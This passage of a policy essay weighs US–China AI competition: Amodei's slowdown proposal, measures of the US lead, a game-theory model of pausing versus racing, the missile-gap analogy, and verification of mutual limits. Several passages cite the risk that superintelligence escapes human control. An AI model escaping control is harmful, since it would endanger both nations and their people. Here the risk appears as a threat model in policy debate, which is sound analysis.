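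The usual measure of the lag, which looks back to when the United States was at China's current level, would not show the loss. In the first case, China ends up where the United States was one month before the slowdown began. That was seven months earlier, so the measured lag is still seven months even though the lead has shrunk to four. In the second case, the measured lag rises to eight months. Someone could sincerely cite those figures as proof that the slowdown had not reduced the US lead.

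Amodei wants to widen the lead through export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, but they partly work against each other. By the earlier estimates, blocking distillation could lengthen a seven-month lead to between 10 and 13.5 months. But if the block ended China's dependence on American progress, a US slowdown would no longer slow China. The longest possible delay would then be 10 to 13.5 months, compared with 10.5 months in the example without a block.

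Amodei has commercial reasons to favor this combination. Rules that bind every American developer would restrain Anthropic's US rivals, and tighter controls would weaken its Chinese rivals. His reasoning could still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask who would decide that the US lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety.

Qian answered in December 2026 that nobody would, because people in Washington never treat any lead as large enough. The record partly supports this. David Sacks argued against regulation whichever estimate of the lead he gave, and Trump has also argued against it while saying that the United States is well ahead.

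Qian thinks the reluctance is largely psychological. When tests show China behind, people turn to its other strengths, such as electricity, talent or data, and imagine that these will soon produce a breakthrough. Qian asks whether China could turn each strength into better models during a slowdown, and concludes that with data it mostly could not. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, apps such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share their data. Developers in both countries therefore begin training on much the same, mostly Western, web data. This first stage of training also matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis estimates that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

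This argument is persuasive about the debate in Washington, but it doesn't prove that today's lead is enough for any particular limit. Amodei's rule doesn't require a minimum lead, since even a short lead allows a short delay. Qian's criticism applies to Amodei's other aim, to keep the lead "as large as possible". Any delay reduces that lead, so people who share the aim can always find a reason to postpone limits.

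Opponents of regulation could answer Qian by saying in advance how large a US lead would have to be for them to accept a given rule. They would need a steadier measure than the backward-looking lag, which a single Chinese release can cut by months.

### Would losing the lead be worse?

Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He gives two reasons in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The first is that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies try to prevent. The second is that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

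Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei skips the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as good software. A lead is dangerous if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and a slightly higher test score may not provide that ability.

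A very large American lead has dangers too. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues also count war among the risks of a race. The other risks they list are that the United States loses the race and that superintelligence escapes control, which would harm both countries whoever built it.

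Roussel and colleagues turned the choice into a mathematical game. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. What they should do depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad a catastrophe would be. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both states fear catastrophe enough to pause out of self-interest.
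- Both race, even if they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but only if they can trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

The fourth outcome is what American opponents of limits fear. The New Indian Express says Amodei's essay assumes it too, and points out that in this model the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe. If so, evidence about accidents might do more than chip controls to make China slow down. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" encourages racing, because racing looks more sensible to a state that expects the winner to gain more.

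The model cannot predict the outcome, since nobody knows the real values, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the model does show what the fourth premise leaves out. Suppose a limit lowers America's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10. The limit is worth having if a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as coming second. If China races on regardless and the limit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only two points, a catastrophe would have to be more than ten times as bad. Someone who fears human extinction may still favor the limit in that case, but someone who mainly fears cyberattacks probably won't.

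### Race rhetoric and the missile gap

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by shutting down debate about how to develop AI well and making other countries feel they had to compete. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that believing in one could help bring it about.

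He and three colleagues have since studied who spreads the idea. Their work is the basis of Transformer's account of how American companies used the idea to seek lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". This is good evidence of the companies' motives. It is harder to establish whether such talk has made either government move faster, because real Chinese progress would have alarmed Washington anyway.

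Critics of this argument often compare it to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The high estimates had helped people who wanted bigger defence budgets or were running for office, and some people in the AI debate have similar interests.

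The AI dispute differs from the missile gap in several ways. Photographs could settle an argument about missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so no single discovery is likely to end the dispute. China is close behind, whereas the Soviet lead was imaginary. Samm Sacks, although a critic of race talk, described the gap between American and Chinese models to ABC News as "narrow and fragile". American models also help Chinese developers improve theirs, while American missiles did not help the Soviet Union build its own. Finally, a surplus missile did no harm unless someone launched it, but an AI system built in a hurry can cause harm by accident.

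### If Americans underrate the threat

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The best case for that view concerns the point when AI can do most AI research. A country that reached that point a few months early might multiply its lead before its rival got there, so a delay that would have mattered little in 2024 could decide who wins. This could happen even if China is not racing now, as long as its companies are close behind when American ones stop to check their work. Beijing could also decide to race later, and if China has strong private models, as Alex Stamos says it may, the American lead is smaller than it looks.

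Restricting American models could hurt defenders too. A security researcher told Axios that limits on access to the best American systems might make it harder for people like him to anticipate what Chinese systems will do. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Mythos within months, so defenders need to find and fix as many flaws as they can before then.

These are good reasons not to limit defenders' access and to keep any unilateral delay short, but they are a weaker case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that its developers would also be most likely to lose control of it in that case. Rivals who expected such growth would also have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive should therefore be more worried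 about losing control.

A mutual limit on AI that builds its own successors would address both fears, and Amodei includes one among the possible agreements with China. Such a limit would be very hard to verify. The New Indian Express observes that, from outside, a data centre training an AI's successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where they could not detect them from a distance. Evaluators embedded in laboratories could check compliance, but nothing the US and China agreed in 2026 would let either country's inspectors into the other's laboratories.
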